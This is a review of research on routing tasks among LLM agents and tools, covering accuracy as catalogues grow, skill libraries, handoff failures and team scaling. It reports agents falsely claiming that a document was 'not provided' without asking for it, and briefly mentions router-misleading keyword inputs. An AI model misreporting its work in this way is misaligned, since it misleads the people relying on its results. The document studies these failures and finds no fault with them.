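Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested routing without voting or aggregation in *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*. They turned 11 years of discussion on a gene-editing forum into 3,332 multiple-choice questions. One was whether a spoiled antibiotic could explain a failed experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on most of the questions, then trained a fifth model as a router. The router picked one of the four models to answer each question and received a reward of +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong.

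On 661 held-out questions, the routed system scored 81.1%, higher than any of its four specialists and DeepSeek-R1, then a leading reasoning model. Since only one specialist answered each question and all four had received the same training, the system's lead over the specialists is a fair measure of the router's contribution.

In a smaller test, three systems each answered 35 of the harder questions three times, for 105 answers per system. The routed system got 67.6% right, DeepSeek-R1 65.7% and the best of the four specialists 61.9%. The routed system therefore got six more answers right than its best specialist and two more than DeepSeek-R1. Three human experts, who had an hour and no reference materials, averaged 73.3%.

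The specialists often failed on different questions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, correctly answered 96 questions that Llama-3.1-8B missed. Each question had five options, so some of these differences come from lucky guesses, which no router can predict. The router also had to be large enough. When Yin and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter router with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, it chose the same specialist for most questions and gained little.

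All the test questions came from the same forum as the training questions, so the router had been trained on many similar ones. The commercial models in the comparison are also old, and none had been trained on the forum's questions. The result shows that a trained router can improve on a set of small specialists, but not whether the system would beat a current general model.

### Engineering

In an engineering system, the router may decide which agent should work on the problem next or which should repair a mistake. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with five agents that analyse a problem, write a mathematical model of it, check the model, solve it and evaluate the solution. Suppose the task is to schedule a shared battery for a group of homes, and the solution charges the battery beyond its capacity. In a fixed sequence, a poor evaluation sends the work back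 to the first agent. EngiAgent's coordinator can instead send it straight to the agent that wrote the faulty constraint, with an explanation of the error.

The researchers compared these two arrangements on 53 problems in areas such as scheduling, design and control. They counted a solution as feasible only if it used the given data and satisfied every required constraint. They checked this numerically, and human experts confirmed the results.

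| Underlying model | One prompt | Fixed sequence | Flexible coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 of 53 | 25 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 21 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 36 | 40 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the coordinator's effect well, because both versions use the same five agents and the same underlying model. The coordinator used 11% more tokens than the fixed sequence with GPT-4o, and 6% to 10% fewer with the other two models, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead. The gains of nine, six and four problems are small for a set of 53, but the coordinator did better with all three models.

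The comparison with a single model is much less fair. The models used 7,000 to 21,000 tokens per problem with one prompt, while the system with the coordinator used 172,000 to 813,000. A single agent with the same solver and checks, and as many chances to correct itself, might have found many of the same solutions. An existing data science agent using DeepSeek-V3 found 15 feasible solutions with less than half the tokens.

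Checking also seems to matter at least as much as flexible routing. When Zhou and colleagues removed the agent that checks the mathematical model, the number of feasible solutions fell sharply. Removing each agent's detailed instructions also caused a large drop. The results therefore support sending errors to the right place within a system that can already detect them, but they don't show that five agents are better than one.

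### Planning problems and exact solvers

In classical planning, a program must find a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as moves that stack blocks in a given order. An exact planner searches through possible sequences and returns a valid plan whenever it finishes. A language model answers without this search and often proposes impossible moves. Some hybrid systems therefore send easy problems to the language model and hard ones to the planner.

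*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) shows why difficulty alone is a poor basis for routing. The study gradually replaced the meaningful names of facts, such as "on table", in block-stacking problems with meaningless ones, leaving the allowed moves and shortest solutions unchanged. The share of problems for which the language model gave a valid plan fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every name changed. The model never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

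A router that measures only a problem's structure, however accurately, gives the original and the renamed version the same score. It therefore treats them alike, even though the language model's chance of success differs by 27.5 points. The researchers found that an old planning formula, which assumes that actions never undo earlier progress, was good at ranking problems by the length of their shortest solution. Its average rank correlation on unfamiliar kinds of problem was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A retrieval model that they had designed and trained for the purpose reached only 0.40.

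The choice among these difficulty scores mattered less for routing than calibrating them against a record of which problems the particular language model had solved before. Debnath and colleagues conclude that knowing a problem's structure can't replace such a record. The language model is the part of the system that is hard to predict, and a change of vocabulary or a new release can make the old threshold wrong.

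The study included only problems that a simple exhaustive search had solved within fixed limits, so routing could not be more accurate than sending every problem to that search. Routing could improve accuracy on larger problems, where the planner sometimes runs out of time and the language model happens to find a plan.

### Medicine

Of the tests above, MedMCQA is the closest to a medical team organised by specialty. Its questions come from medical entrance exams in 21 subjects, and Skill-MoE picks three models for each question according to the knowledge it needs. Skill-MoE scored 59.4%, compared with 56.9% for five votes by one small model. But a fixed set of the three models that did best on the practice questions was just as accurate. It scored 59.3% when the models revised their answers after seeing one another's, and 60.7% with three rounds of discussion. These two methods made six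 and nine calls per question, while Skill-MoE made four. Choosing different models for different medical subjects therefore reduced the number of calls but did not clearly improve accuracy, and a single answer from Qwen2.5-72B scored almost 10 points higher.

The best small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 67.1% on the practice questions and 55.4% on the test. That drop is far too large to be chance for sets of 504 and 4,183 questions, so the two sets must differ in difficulty or content. The model strengths that a router learned from the practice questions may therefore not have carried over to the test.

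The pool also included a version of Llama 3 tuned for medicine. It answered 42.9% of the practice questions correctly and ranked 13th of 16, behind a mathematics model (52.4%) and a coding model (50.8%). An operator who assigned questions by a model's name would have chosen badly, as with the finance and medical models in LLMRouterBench.

Combining several opinions was harder in medicine too. To select an aggregator, Chen and colleagues showed each model one correct explanation and two incorrect ones for each practice question. The best aggregators, which included Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly 53.4% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B had answered 67.1% correctly when it worked alone. This test is harsher than normal use, where two or three of the explanations may be correct, but it shows that a persuasive wrong explanation can lead a model away from an answer it would have found by itself.

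Many designs for medical teams give one model several roles, such as cardiologist and radiologist. A fair test would compare the team with a vote among the same number of answers from the same model without roles. It would also include a team whose roles don't match the case. If that team did equally well, the benefit would come from the extra answers and not from the specialties. Hu and colleagues found that expert personas lowered small models' accuracy on knowledge questions, which is a reason to expect little from roles alone. Exam questions are also a limited measure of these teams because they include all the relevant facts, while a real consultation may depend on which specialist asks for a test or notices a missing symptom.

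### Where the gains appear

The table compares measured gains, in percentage points unless otherwise noted. The third column shows the best available estimate of what the router itself added.

| Field | Gain over a single model | Router's own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding tasks | 6.2 | 3.7 with a simple table, 2.5 more with ACRouter |
| Coding agents | −12.5 against GPT-5.4 | not measured |
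| Mathematics and physics contests | not measured | not measured |
| Mixed-subject exams (MMLU-Pro) | 7.0 over five votes | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 4.2 over five votes | 0 to 3.4 |
| Genomics | 6 more right answers in 105 | the whole gain |
| Engineering | not measured at equal budget | 4 to 9 more problems of 53 |
| Medical exams | 2.5 over five votes | none clear |

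Routing is more likely to help when the workload mixes tasks that need different abilities and the single model has an obvious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 was weak at writing tests, and the small models had several weaknesses across the subjects in MMLU-Pro. Medical exams also cover many subjects, but a model that is good at one may tend to be good at the others, which would leave less to gain from routing.

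Fields also differ in how easily a system can find out that it chose badly. A system can run code or check an engineering solution against its constraints. ACRouter uses such checks to make better choices next time, while EngiAgent uses them to send the current mistake to an agent that can fix it. A system can't test a medical answer this way when it gives it, so a router for medicine has to rely on similar past cases whose outcomes are known.

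## How tasks get sent to the wrong specialist

A router can choose the wrong specialist when a task fits more than one category, needs two specialists at once, or contains words that suggest the wrong subject. It can also misroute tasks involving tools that did not exist when developers trained it. The risk grows with the number of agents, because more of them look alike.

### Tasks that fit several categories or need several specialists

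Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied a workplace assistant with overlapping agents, including several email clients, several project trackers, and three writing tools called Improve, Paraphraser and Proofreader. Suppose a user pastes in a contract clause and writes "check this before I send it". Proofreader would correct the spelling, which is probably what the user wants, but Paraphraser might change the clause's meaning by replacing "may" with "must".

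People find these choices hard too. When three trained linguists labelled real requests to the assistant, they generally agreed on which tools were relevant but often disagreed about which was best. Some labels that name one best tool will therefore be arbitrary, but training a router on them does no harm when the tools are interchangeable.

Other tasks need knowledge from two fields. Suppose a student writes a Python program to simulate a capacitor charging through a resistor, and the voltage swings more and more wildly instead of settling. At each time step Δt, the program updates the voltage V using

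new V = V + (Δt / RC) × (supply voltage − V),

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. Each step multiplies the distance from the final voltage by 1 − Δt/RC. If RC is 1 millisecond and the time step is 2.5 milliseconds, that factor is −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows by half at every step. A coding specialist may find no bug, because the program does what the student intended. A circuit specialist may reply that such a circuit cannot oscillate. Both would be right, but the student needs to hear that the time step is too long for this circuit. A task classifier that has to choose between "coding" and "circuits" loses half of the problem either way.

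A classifier can instead give a task several labels. In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on records of an agent's successful runs to replace the language model that chose the agent's tools. In one test, the classifier predicted which simulated apps, such as Gmail and Spotify, each task required. It scored 97 out of 100, compared with 88 for a language model given a few examples. However, the test included only a handful of apps, and it counted the apps used in a successful run as the correct answer.

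### Words that suggest the wrong task

A router that relies on surface features fails when those features don't match the task. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 26 short cases, each with a written description and some flags about the task. The router had to choose whether to call a tool, run code, split the task into parts or only reason about it. The flags matched the description in 16 cases and were misleading or missing in the other 10.

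| Router | Matching flags | Misleading or missing flags |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice every time | 25% | 20% |
| Rules based on keywords and flags | 100% | 0% |
| Word statistics from the description | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The router that used word statistics got all ten misleading cases right without a language model. The rules therefore failed because of the features they used, not because the tasks were hard. Chen and colleagues designed those ten cases to defeat the rules, so the result doesn't show how often real requests would defeat them.

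A learned router that reads the whole request can still depend on particular words. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) added mathematics or coding terms to writing, science and role-play questions that a router had been sending to a weak model. The router then sent, on average, 98% of the questions to the strong model. People can also write inputs designed to mislead a router.

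### Tools the router has not seen before

A router may have little information about a tool that an operator has added or renamed. Levy and colleagues measured the effect of each change by having their classifier rank an app's tools for each task. If a task needed three tools, the classifier's score was the share of those three that it ranked in its top three.

When Levy and colleagues removed all examples of an app from the training data, the average score for that app fell from 83.6% to 37.7%. This was still a little better than an ordinary embedding search, which scored 32.8%, and far better than chance. Adding one recorded run raised the score by 43 points for a phone app with 30 tools but lowered it by 13 points for Spotify, which had 91. They suggest that one run makes the few tools it used seem much more likely than the rest. The Spotify test had only 17 tasks, so the size of that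 drop is uncertain.

Renaming tools sharply lowered the classifier's average score, because it used each tool's name to look up a record of how often successful runs had used that tool. Changing every name from the "send_email" style to "sendEmail" cut the score from 79.3% to 55.2%. Replacing words in the names with synonyms cut it to 36.4%, because the new words often resembled the names of other tools. Transferring the usage records to the new names kept the score within 0.1 points of the original. An operator who keeps those records up to date can therefore avoid almost all of the loss without retraining, at least if the router also has good descriptions of the tools. Without any descriptions, replacing the names with meaningless codes lowered the score by about 14 points even when the records were transferred.

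### Categories that ignore difficulty

A router can identify a task's subject correctly and still choose the wrong model, because tasks in the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. The equations x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and x² − 61y² = 1 are both algebra. The first takes a few seconds to solve, but the smallest solution to the second in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. An algebra specialist might solve the first and fail on the second, while a generalist that reasons at length might solve both. A router that considers only the subject would send both to the specialist.

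Kassem and colleagues built the DSC benchmark (for "diverse, simple and categorized") to find out whether routers respond to a question's difficulty or only to its category. It includes many easy questions, such as "Calculate 15 − 62", that a weak model should answer as well as a strong one. The researchers tested routers from RouteLLM and two commercial routers from Amazon. The table shows the share of questions that each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

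| Questions | RouteLLM (matrix factorisation) | Amazon, Llama models | Amazon, Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 100% | 70% | 64% |
| Simple coding | 100% | 32% | 30% |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8% | 24% | 7% |
| MT-Bench mathematics | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| MT-Bench writing | 20% | 75% | 70% |

The RouteLLM router routed questions by category. It sent even the easiest mathematics and coding questions to GPT-4o, and most writing questions to the much weaker Llama 3 8B. Changing the confidence threshold did not separate hard questions from easy ones. Within a narrow range of thresholds, the share of MT-Bench mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero.

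Kassem and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the commercial routers have the same limitations. Both Amazon routers sent most of the simple arithmetic to the stronger model but most of the simple coding questions to the weaker one.

Sending an easy question to a strong model wastes money but does not reduce accuracy. Accuracy falls when a hard question belongs to a category that the router treats as easy. RouteLLM's router sent 16 of the 20 writing questions in MT-Bench and 18 of the 20 humanities questions to Llama 3 8B. Kassem and colleagues did not report how much worse those answers were, so their results don't show how many wrong answers this routing caused. The models they tested are also all old.

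### How accuracy falls as the list of agents grows

Gillespie and Perry measured routing accuracy for the workplace assistant as its catalogue grew from 10 agents with 51 tools to 110 agents with 584 tools. They gave GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the list of tools and asked each model to choose the right ones for a request. GPT-4o generated the 4,105 test requests. Some requests named the tool, such as "send a Gmail", and the routers scored above 90% on these at every catalogue size. The results below are for requests that only described the need, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline".

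Several tools may suit one request, so the researchers used F1, as in the finance test described earlier. Here it combines precision (the share of the router's choices that were valid) with recall (the share of the valid tools that it chose):

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose three tools are valid and the router picks two, one of them valid. Precision is 50%, recall is 33% and F1 is 40%.

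When GPT-5.4 was the router, average F1 fell from 58.2% with 51 tools to 42.1% with 584. The other two models declined similarly. Precision fell from 68% to 60% and recall from 55% to 37%, so the router mainly missed valid tools.

Part of this decline comes from how F1 is calculated, not from misrouting. The average number of valid tools per request grew from 1.6 to 3.2, because the larger catalogue contained more tools that did the same job. If Gmail is the only email agent and the router chooses it, F1 is 100%. If the operator adds Outlook and either would do, choosing only Gmail gives a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%, although the user gets the same result. Extra valid tools don't lower precision in this way, so its 8-point fall is clearer evidence that the router made more wrong choices.

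General-purpose agents caused the most errors. The catalogue always included a general assistant, a knowledge search and a web search, whose broad descriptions could fit almost any request. With the full catalogue, 19% of the router's choices were general agents when a more specific one was right. For example, a router might send a request for a colleague's open bug reports to the knowledge search instead of the project tracker. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) describes a similar tendency in trained routers to rely too much on broadly competent models when questions cover many subjects.

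Another 14% of choices went to tools for a different kind of job. Only about 3% went to the wrong tool among several of the same kind, probably because similar tools were often equally valid.

### What a shortlist can recover

A shortlist reduces the number of tools the router chooses from. Gillespie and Perry embedded every tool description and each request, then gave the router only the 20 tools closest to the request. They also tested a perfect shortlist, which contained every valid tool and enough random ones to bring the total to 20. The table shows F1 for GPT-5.4.

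| Catalogue | Full list | Shortlist of 20 | Perfect shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 tools | 58.2% | 64.7% | 79.0% |
| 584 tools | 42.1% | 52.5% | 68.8% |
| Decline | 16.1 points | 12.2 points | 10.2 points |

Gillespie and Perry use these results to separate two problems, which they call the retrieval gap and the confusion gap. The retrieval gap is the 16 points between the real and the perfect shortlist at full size, which better search could reduce. The confusion gap is the 10 points lost even with the perfect shortlist, because the router chose worse although the shortlist contained every valid tool.

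The two gaps do not add up to the decline in the first column. With 51 tools, the real shortlist already scored 14 points below the perfect one, and adding more tools widened this retrieval gap by only 2 points. Finding the right tools is therefore a problem at every size, and most of the decline that remains with the real shortlist also appears with the perfect one. The confusion gap comes partly from the growing number of valid tools. The perfect shortlist also always listed the valid tools first, which raised its score by about 4 points because routers tend to pick tools near the top.

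With the full catalogue, shortlists raised F1 by 10 to 11 points for all three models. To see whether this held for real users, Gillespie and Perry collected 1,435 requests to the deployed assistant. A separate search based on GPT-5.4 suggested five tools for each request, and the linguists marked each suggestion as the best option, also valid, or not applicable. They could add other tools but did in only 13 cases.

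| Router | Generated requests, full list | Generated requests, shortlist | Real requests, full list | Real requests, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.1% | 52.5% | 27.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 51.9% | 36.2% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.9% | 32.2% | 45.5% |

The gains on real requests were at least as large as on generated ones for two of the models and slightly smaller for GPT-5.1. But scores on real requests, which contained misspellings, fragments and vague wording, were lower throughout. Even with a shortlist, the router found at least one valid tool for only 60% of real requests, compared with 80% of generated ones.

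Most of the benefit came from removing general agents from the list, which cut the share of choices that wrongly went to them from 19% to 4%. But for about 9% of requests, the shortlist left out every valid tool, so the router could not choose a correct one.

The gain also depended on which agents the requests needed. For 731 requests whose intended tools were present at every catalogue size, the shortlist added only 3.1 points with the full catalogue. The search method mattered more. A shortlist based on matching words scored 32.8%, lower than GPT-5.4 scored with the full list, because workplace tools share much of their vocabulary.

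Search can also work with far larger catalogues if the model making the choice is good enough. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested a search system on collections of 1,000 to 79,141 skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for an agent. With GPT-5.4 mini, the system's results dropped once the collection reached 50,000.

### Similar skills in one library

An operator can avoid routing between agents by merging them into a single agent, which treats each original agent as a skill and chooses which one to use. In tests that merged teams of three or four agents, accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics, rose from 84% to 88% on questions that required facts from several documents, and stayed at 100% on short coding problems. The merged agent used about half as many tokens as the team. Merging is easiest when the agents take turns in a fixed order and all see the same information.

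The merged agent still has to select the right skill, however, and this becomes harder as the library grows. In experiments with synthetic libraries, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini selected the right skill more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily once there were more than about 30 and was only about 20% with 200. The following curve fits the results closely:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N / κ)^γ).

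N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o, κ was 83.5 and γ was 1.56. With α at about 97%, the curve gives an accuracy of 67% for 50 skills, 42% for 100 and 20% for 200. Accuracy drops sharply past a critical size, but without a sudden break, so an operator can't tell from the curve exactly when to stop adding skills. Newer models may cope with much larger libraries.

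Similarity between skills caused much of the decline. One test used pairs of similar skills, such as one described as "add all numbers together" and one that computes their mean. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made no mistakes with 20 unrelated skills, but their accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower when the 20 skills formed ten similar pairs. With ten groups of three similar skills, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o mini 37%. Longer instructions for each skill made no clear difference.

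These results suggest that an operator should look for skills with similar descriptions before worrying about the total number of skills. Merging skills that do the same thing removes an unnecessary choice, and more specific descriptions can help distinguish those that do different things. For example, "compute a rolling seven-day average" is harder to confuse with other skills than "process data".

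### Choosing in stages

Another remedy is hierarchical choice, in which a model first picks a group of skills and then one skill within that group. In the same synthetic setting, with at least 60 skills in groups of three, this method raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

Hierarchical routing looked less useful in the workplace assistant. GPT-5.4 first chose one or more agents, then chose among their tools, and reached an F1 of 47.9% with the full catalogue. A shortlist of individual tools reached 52.5%. This is compatible with the synthetic experiments, because they did not include a shortlist and the hierarchy still beat choosing from the full list (42.1%).

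The groups were also organised differently. The synthetic libraries put similar skills together, so the model first chose between clearly different jobs, such as adding numbers and writing emails. Gillespie and Perry grouped tools by the agent they belonged to, with Gmail's tools in one group and Outlook's in another, so the model first had to choose between similar agents. It selected 1.2 agents on average, and for 17% of requests none of them was right, so it could not reach a valid tool.

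The synthetic test may also exaggerate the benefit. Some groups contained near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", but only one of the three counted as correct. So some of the errors that hierarchical choice prevented would not have mattered to a user.

A hierarchy is less risky if the search can leave a bad branch. *SkillGATE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method that explores groups of skills repeatedly and can move sideways to a related group when the current one gives poor results. On a library of 26,262 skills, it ranked the right skill first 16.3% more often than the best competing method that did not use a second model to reorder the results. A simpler option is to let the first stage keep several groups, though the second stage then has a longer list to choose from.

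### How often misrouting causes the failure

Better routing improves the final result only if bad routing was causing tasks to fail. Levy and colleagues tested this by running an agent on 24 tasks that involved a phone, Spotify and a note-taking app. They compared two versions that differed only in whether GPT-5.4 or their own small classifier shortlisted the tools.

| | Succeeded with GPT-5.4's shortlist | Failed with GPT-5.4's shortlist |
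|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with the classifier's shortlist | 5 | 2 |
| Failed with the classifier's shortlist | 3 | 14 |

The agent failed 17 tasks with the classifier and also failed 14 of those with GPT-5.4. Levy and colleagues conclude that those 14 tasks were hard or that the agent went wrong later, so a better shortlist would not have helped.

This is evidence that swapping one selector for the other rarely mattered, but it doesn't rule out tool selection as the cause of the failures. The researchers had trained the classifier to copy the choices GPT-5.4 made in successful runs, so both selectors could easily miss the same tools. To rule this out, they would have needed to give the agent the right tools for the 14 tasks and see whether it still failed.

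*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to that test. On tasks from the benchmark SkillsBench, agents succeeded 33.8% of the time without the relevant skill and 47.2% with it. More than half of the attempts failed even with the right skill, which supports the view that selection is often not the main problem. On test tasks that the researchers had chosen because they depended heavily on a skill, success rose much more, from 16.8% to 67.6%, so choosing the wrong skill for such tasks could greatly reduce the success rate.

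*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined failures in four other multi-agent systems, in which GPT-4o planned the work and directed the agents that carried it out. In all four, human reviewers blamed GPT-4o more often than those agents, and in one system it accounted for 79% of failures. But these failures include poor planning and mistakes in reconciling conflicting reports as well as routing errors, so misrouting alone could account for a much smaller share.

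Counting failures also misses cases where the agent chose badly but still succeeded. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can choose an irrelevant skill and still pass the final check through trial and error. To find these cases, an operator has to record which agent or skill the system chose, as well as whether the task succeeded.

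## What goes wrong between agents after a task is handed over

A simple router makes one handoff and can pass on the question word for word. In many multi-agent systems, however, one agent plans the work, others do parts of it, and another assembles the result. Each agent depends on what the previous one wrote, so the final answer can be wrong even when the system picks the right specialist every time.

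### A beam design that passes through three agents

Suppose a student asks the tutoring service to design an aluminium beam, 0.5 m long and 40 mm wide. One end is fixed to a wall, and a 20 kg motor hangs from the other. The loaded end may sink by at most 2 mm. A planning agent divides the task, a mechanics specialist calculates the beam's thickness, and a third agent draws the beam and writes the report.

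Ignoring the beam's own weight, the free end sinks by

δ = 4FL³ / (E b h³),

where F is the motor's weight (196 N), L the length, b the width and h the thickness. E is the stiffness of the material, about 70 GPa for aluminium and 200 GPa for steel. The table shows what happens if the planning agent's message leaves something out.

| What the specialist receives | Thickness it chooses | How far the aluminium beam sinks |
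|---|---|---|
| The full task | 26 mm | 2.0 mm |
| No material, so it assumes steel | 18.3 mm | 5.7 mm |
| "Load: 20", which it reads as newtons | 12.1 mm | about 20 mm |

The specialist's arithmetic is correct in all three cases. The third agent could catch the mistake by putting the thickness back into the formula with the student's original figures. But it may leave that check to the specialist, which may leave it to the planner. The third agent might also recalculate the thickness with a different safety margin, and the report would then contain two answers. If the specialist notices that the material is missing but can't return the task, it has to guess.

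Recent agents still make mistakes like these. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs of agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that delegated work frequently dropped, narrowed or widened the original limits, such as price ceilings. Lead agents often submitted their work before others had replied, and some wrote that a document was "not provided" when they had never contacted the agent that had it. Each agent in these tests acted for a different person or organisation and kept its files private, which made sharing information harder than in a team with one operator.

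### How common each failure is

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Human experts helped develop the types, and a language model then labelled most of the runs.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
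| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The failure types that most resemble a bad handoff are rare. Withholding information accounts for 0.85% of failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. But the types overlap. The missing material in the beam example could count as withheld information, a failure to ask for clarification or an incomplete check. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error message and that language models disagree about why a run failed. Some of the common types, such as repeating steps, also occur when an agent works alone, so the shares do not measure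 the harm from dividing the work. Most of the models were from GPT-4o's generation.

Developers' bug reports mention handoffs much more often than tasks going to the wrong agent. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) found 944 reports about multi-agent systems among 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects. Of these, 62 were about coordination and handoffs, 42 about lost shared context, and 36 about agents that saw different versions of the same information. In one report, agents kept using the placeholder "example.com" instead of the domain the user had specified.

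Only seven reports concerned failures in task allocation, and four concerned duplicated tasks. Agent selection, a separate type that also covers routing mistakes, has at most 40 reports, because the second-largest type in its group has 40. Allocation and selection together therefore make up no more than 5% of the total. These figures count complaints, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. A handoff that crashes is easy to notice, but a wrong specialist may return a plausible answer that nobody reports.

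### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- in an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them;
- in a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks what comes back;
- in a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree;
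- a hybrid team has a lead agent, but its workers can also message one another.

The 2026 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Every system had the same instructions and tools for a given task. The table shows average success rates, some calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
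|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

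The largest relative gain in the paper was 80.8% (28 points), and the largest relative loss was 70.0% (40 points). The average relative change across all the teams and benchmarks was close to zero (−0.3%).

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another searches the news and a third looks at operations. But in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages took effort but added no information.

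In the main experiments, the members of a team were copies of the same model, so the results show the effect of dividing work among agents, not of sending it to a better specialist.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second number also loses statistical significance when the researchers correct for testing many effects at once, or for having only six benchmarks.

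The 45% threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, all from the software and command-line tasks. In the office tasks, however, a decentralised team gained 3.5 points even though the single agent already solved 63%. An operator whose single agent is already strong has good reason to expect less from a team, but 45% is not a reliable cut-off.

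The evidence that teams do worse on tasks with many tools is weaker. Coordination does take more turns, with an average of 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid team, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues argue that this leaves each agent too little of its budget for handling many tools. Yet centralised teams did only 1.2% worse than a single agent in the office tasks, which had 16 tools, and 19.2% worse in the command-line tasks, which had two. Kim and colleagues also cite a 21% success rate for hybrid teams in the office tasks as a sign of collapse, but elsewhere they report that these teams did only 1.2% worse than a single agent there, which would mean a success rate of about 62%. The effect of tool count, like the threshold, is not statistically significant after the correction for having six benchmarks.

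### What a central checker can catch

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors estimate how much extra work a team's coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers it gives. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Centralised teams, in which a lead agent checks the work, failed 53.7% on average. This checking therefore seems to prevent the extra failures of independent teams, but the average result is only about as good as a single agent's.

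Checking helped more with missing context than with numbers. Centralised teams left out relevant facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Centralised teams made numerical errors, including unit conversion mistakes, in 18.3% of cases, compared with 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents. A lead agent also divides the work and combines the answers, so these differences may not all come from checking.

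Cemri and colleagues tested a checker more directly in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Adding a step that checked the program against the original goal raised the success rate by 15.6 points, and clearer role instructions raised it by 9.4. The extra step also used more computation, so a single agent with the same check might have improved too.

A checker is of little use if it only rereads what other agents wrote. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose agents worked in sequence. In one case, the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, yet the team gave a confident probability.

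Debates have a similar weakness. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates between open-weight models that ended in a wrong answer. They found that 94.9% of these debates failed to correct errors and 83.4% had a problem with reaching consensus. The first figure means little, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has by definition not corrected its errors.

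Groups kept the right answer about 91% of the time when most agents started with it, but reached it only about 34% of the time when most started with a wrong answer. Agents in a correct minority were more than twice as likely to lose the argument as to change the group's answer.

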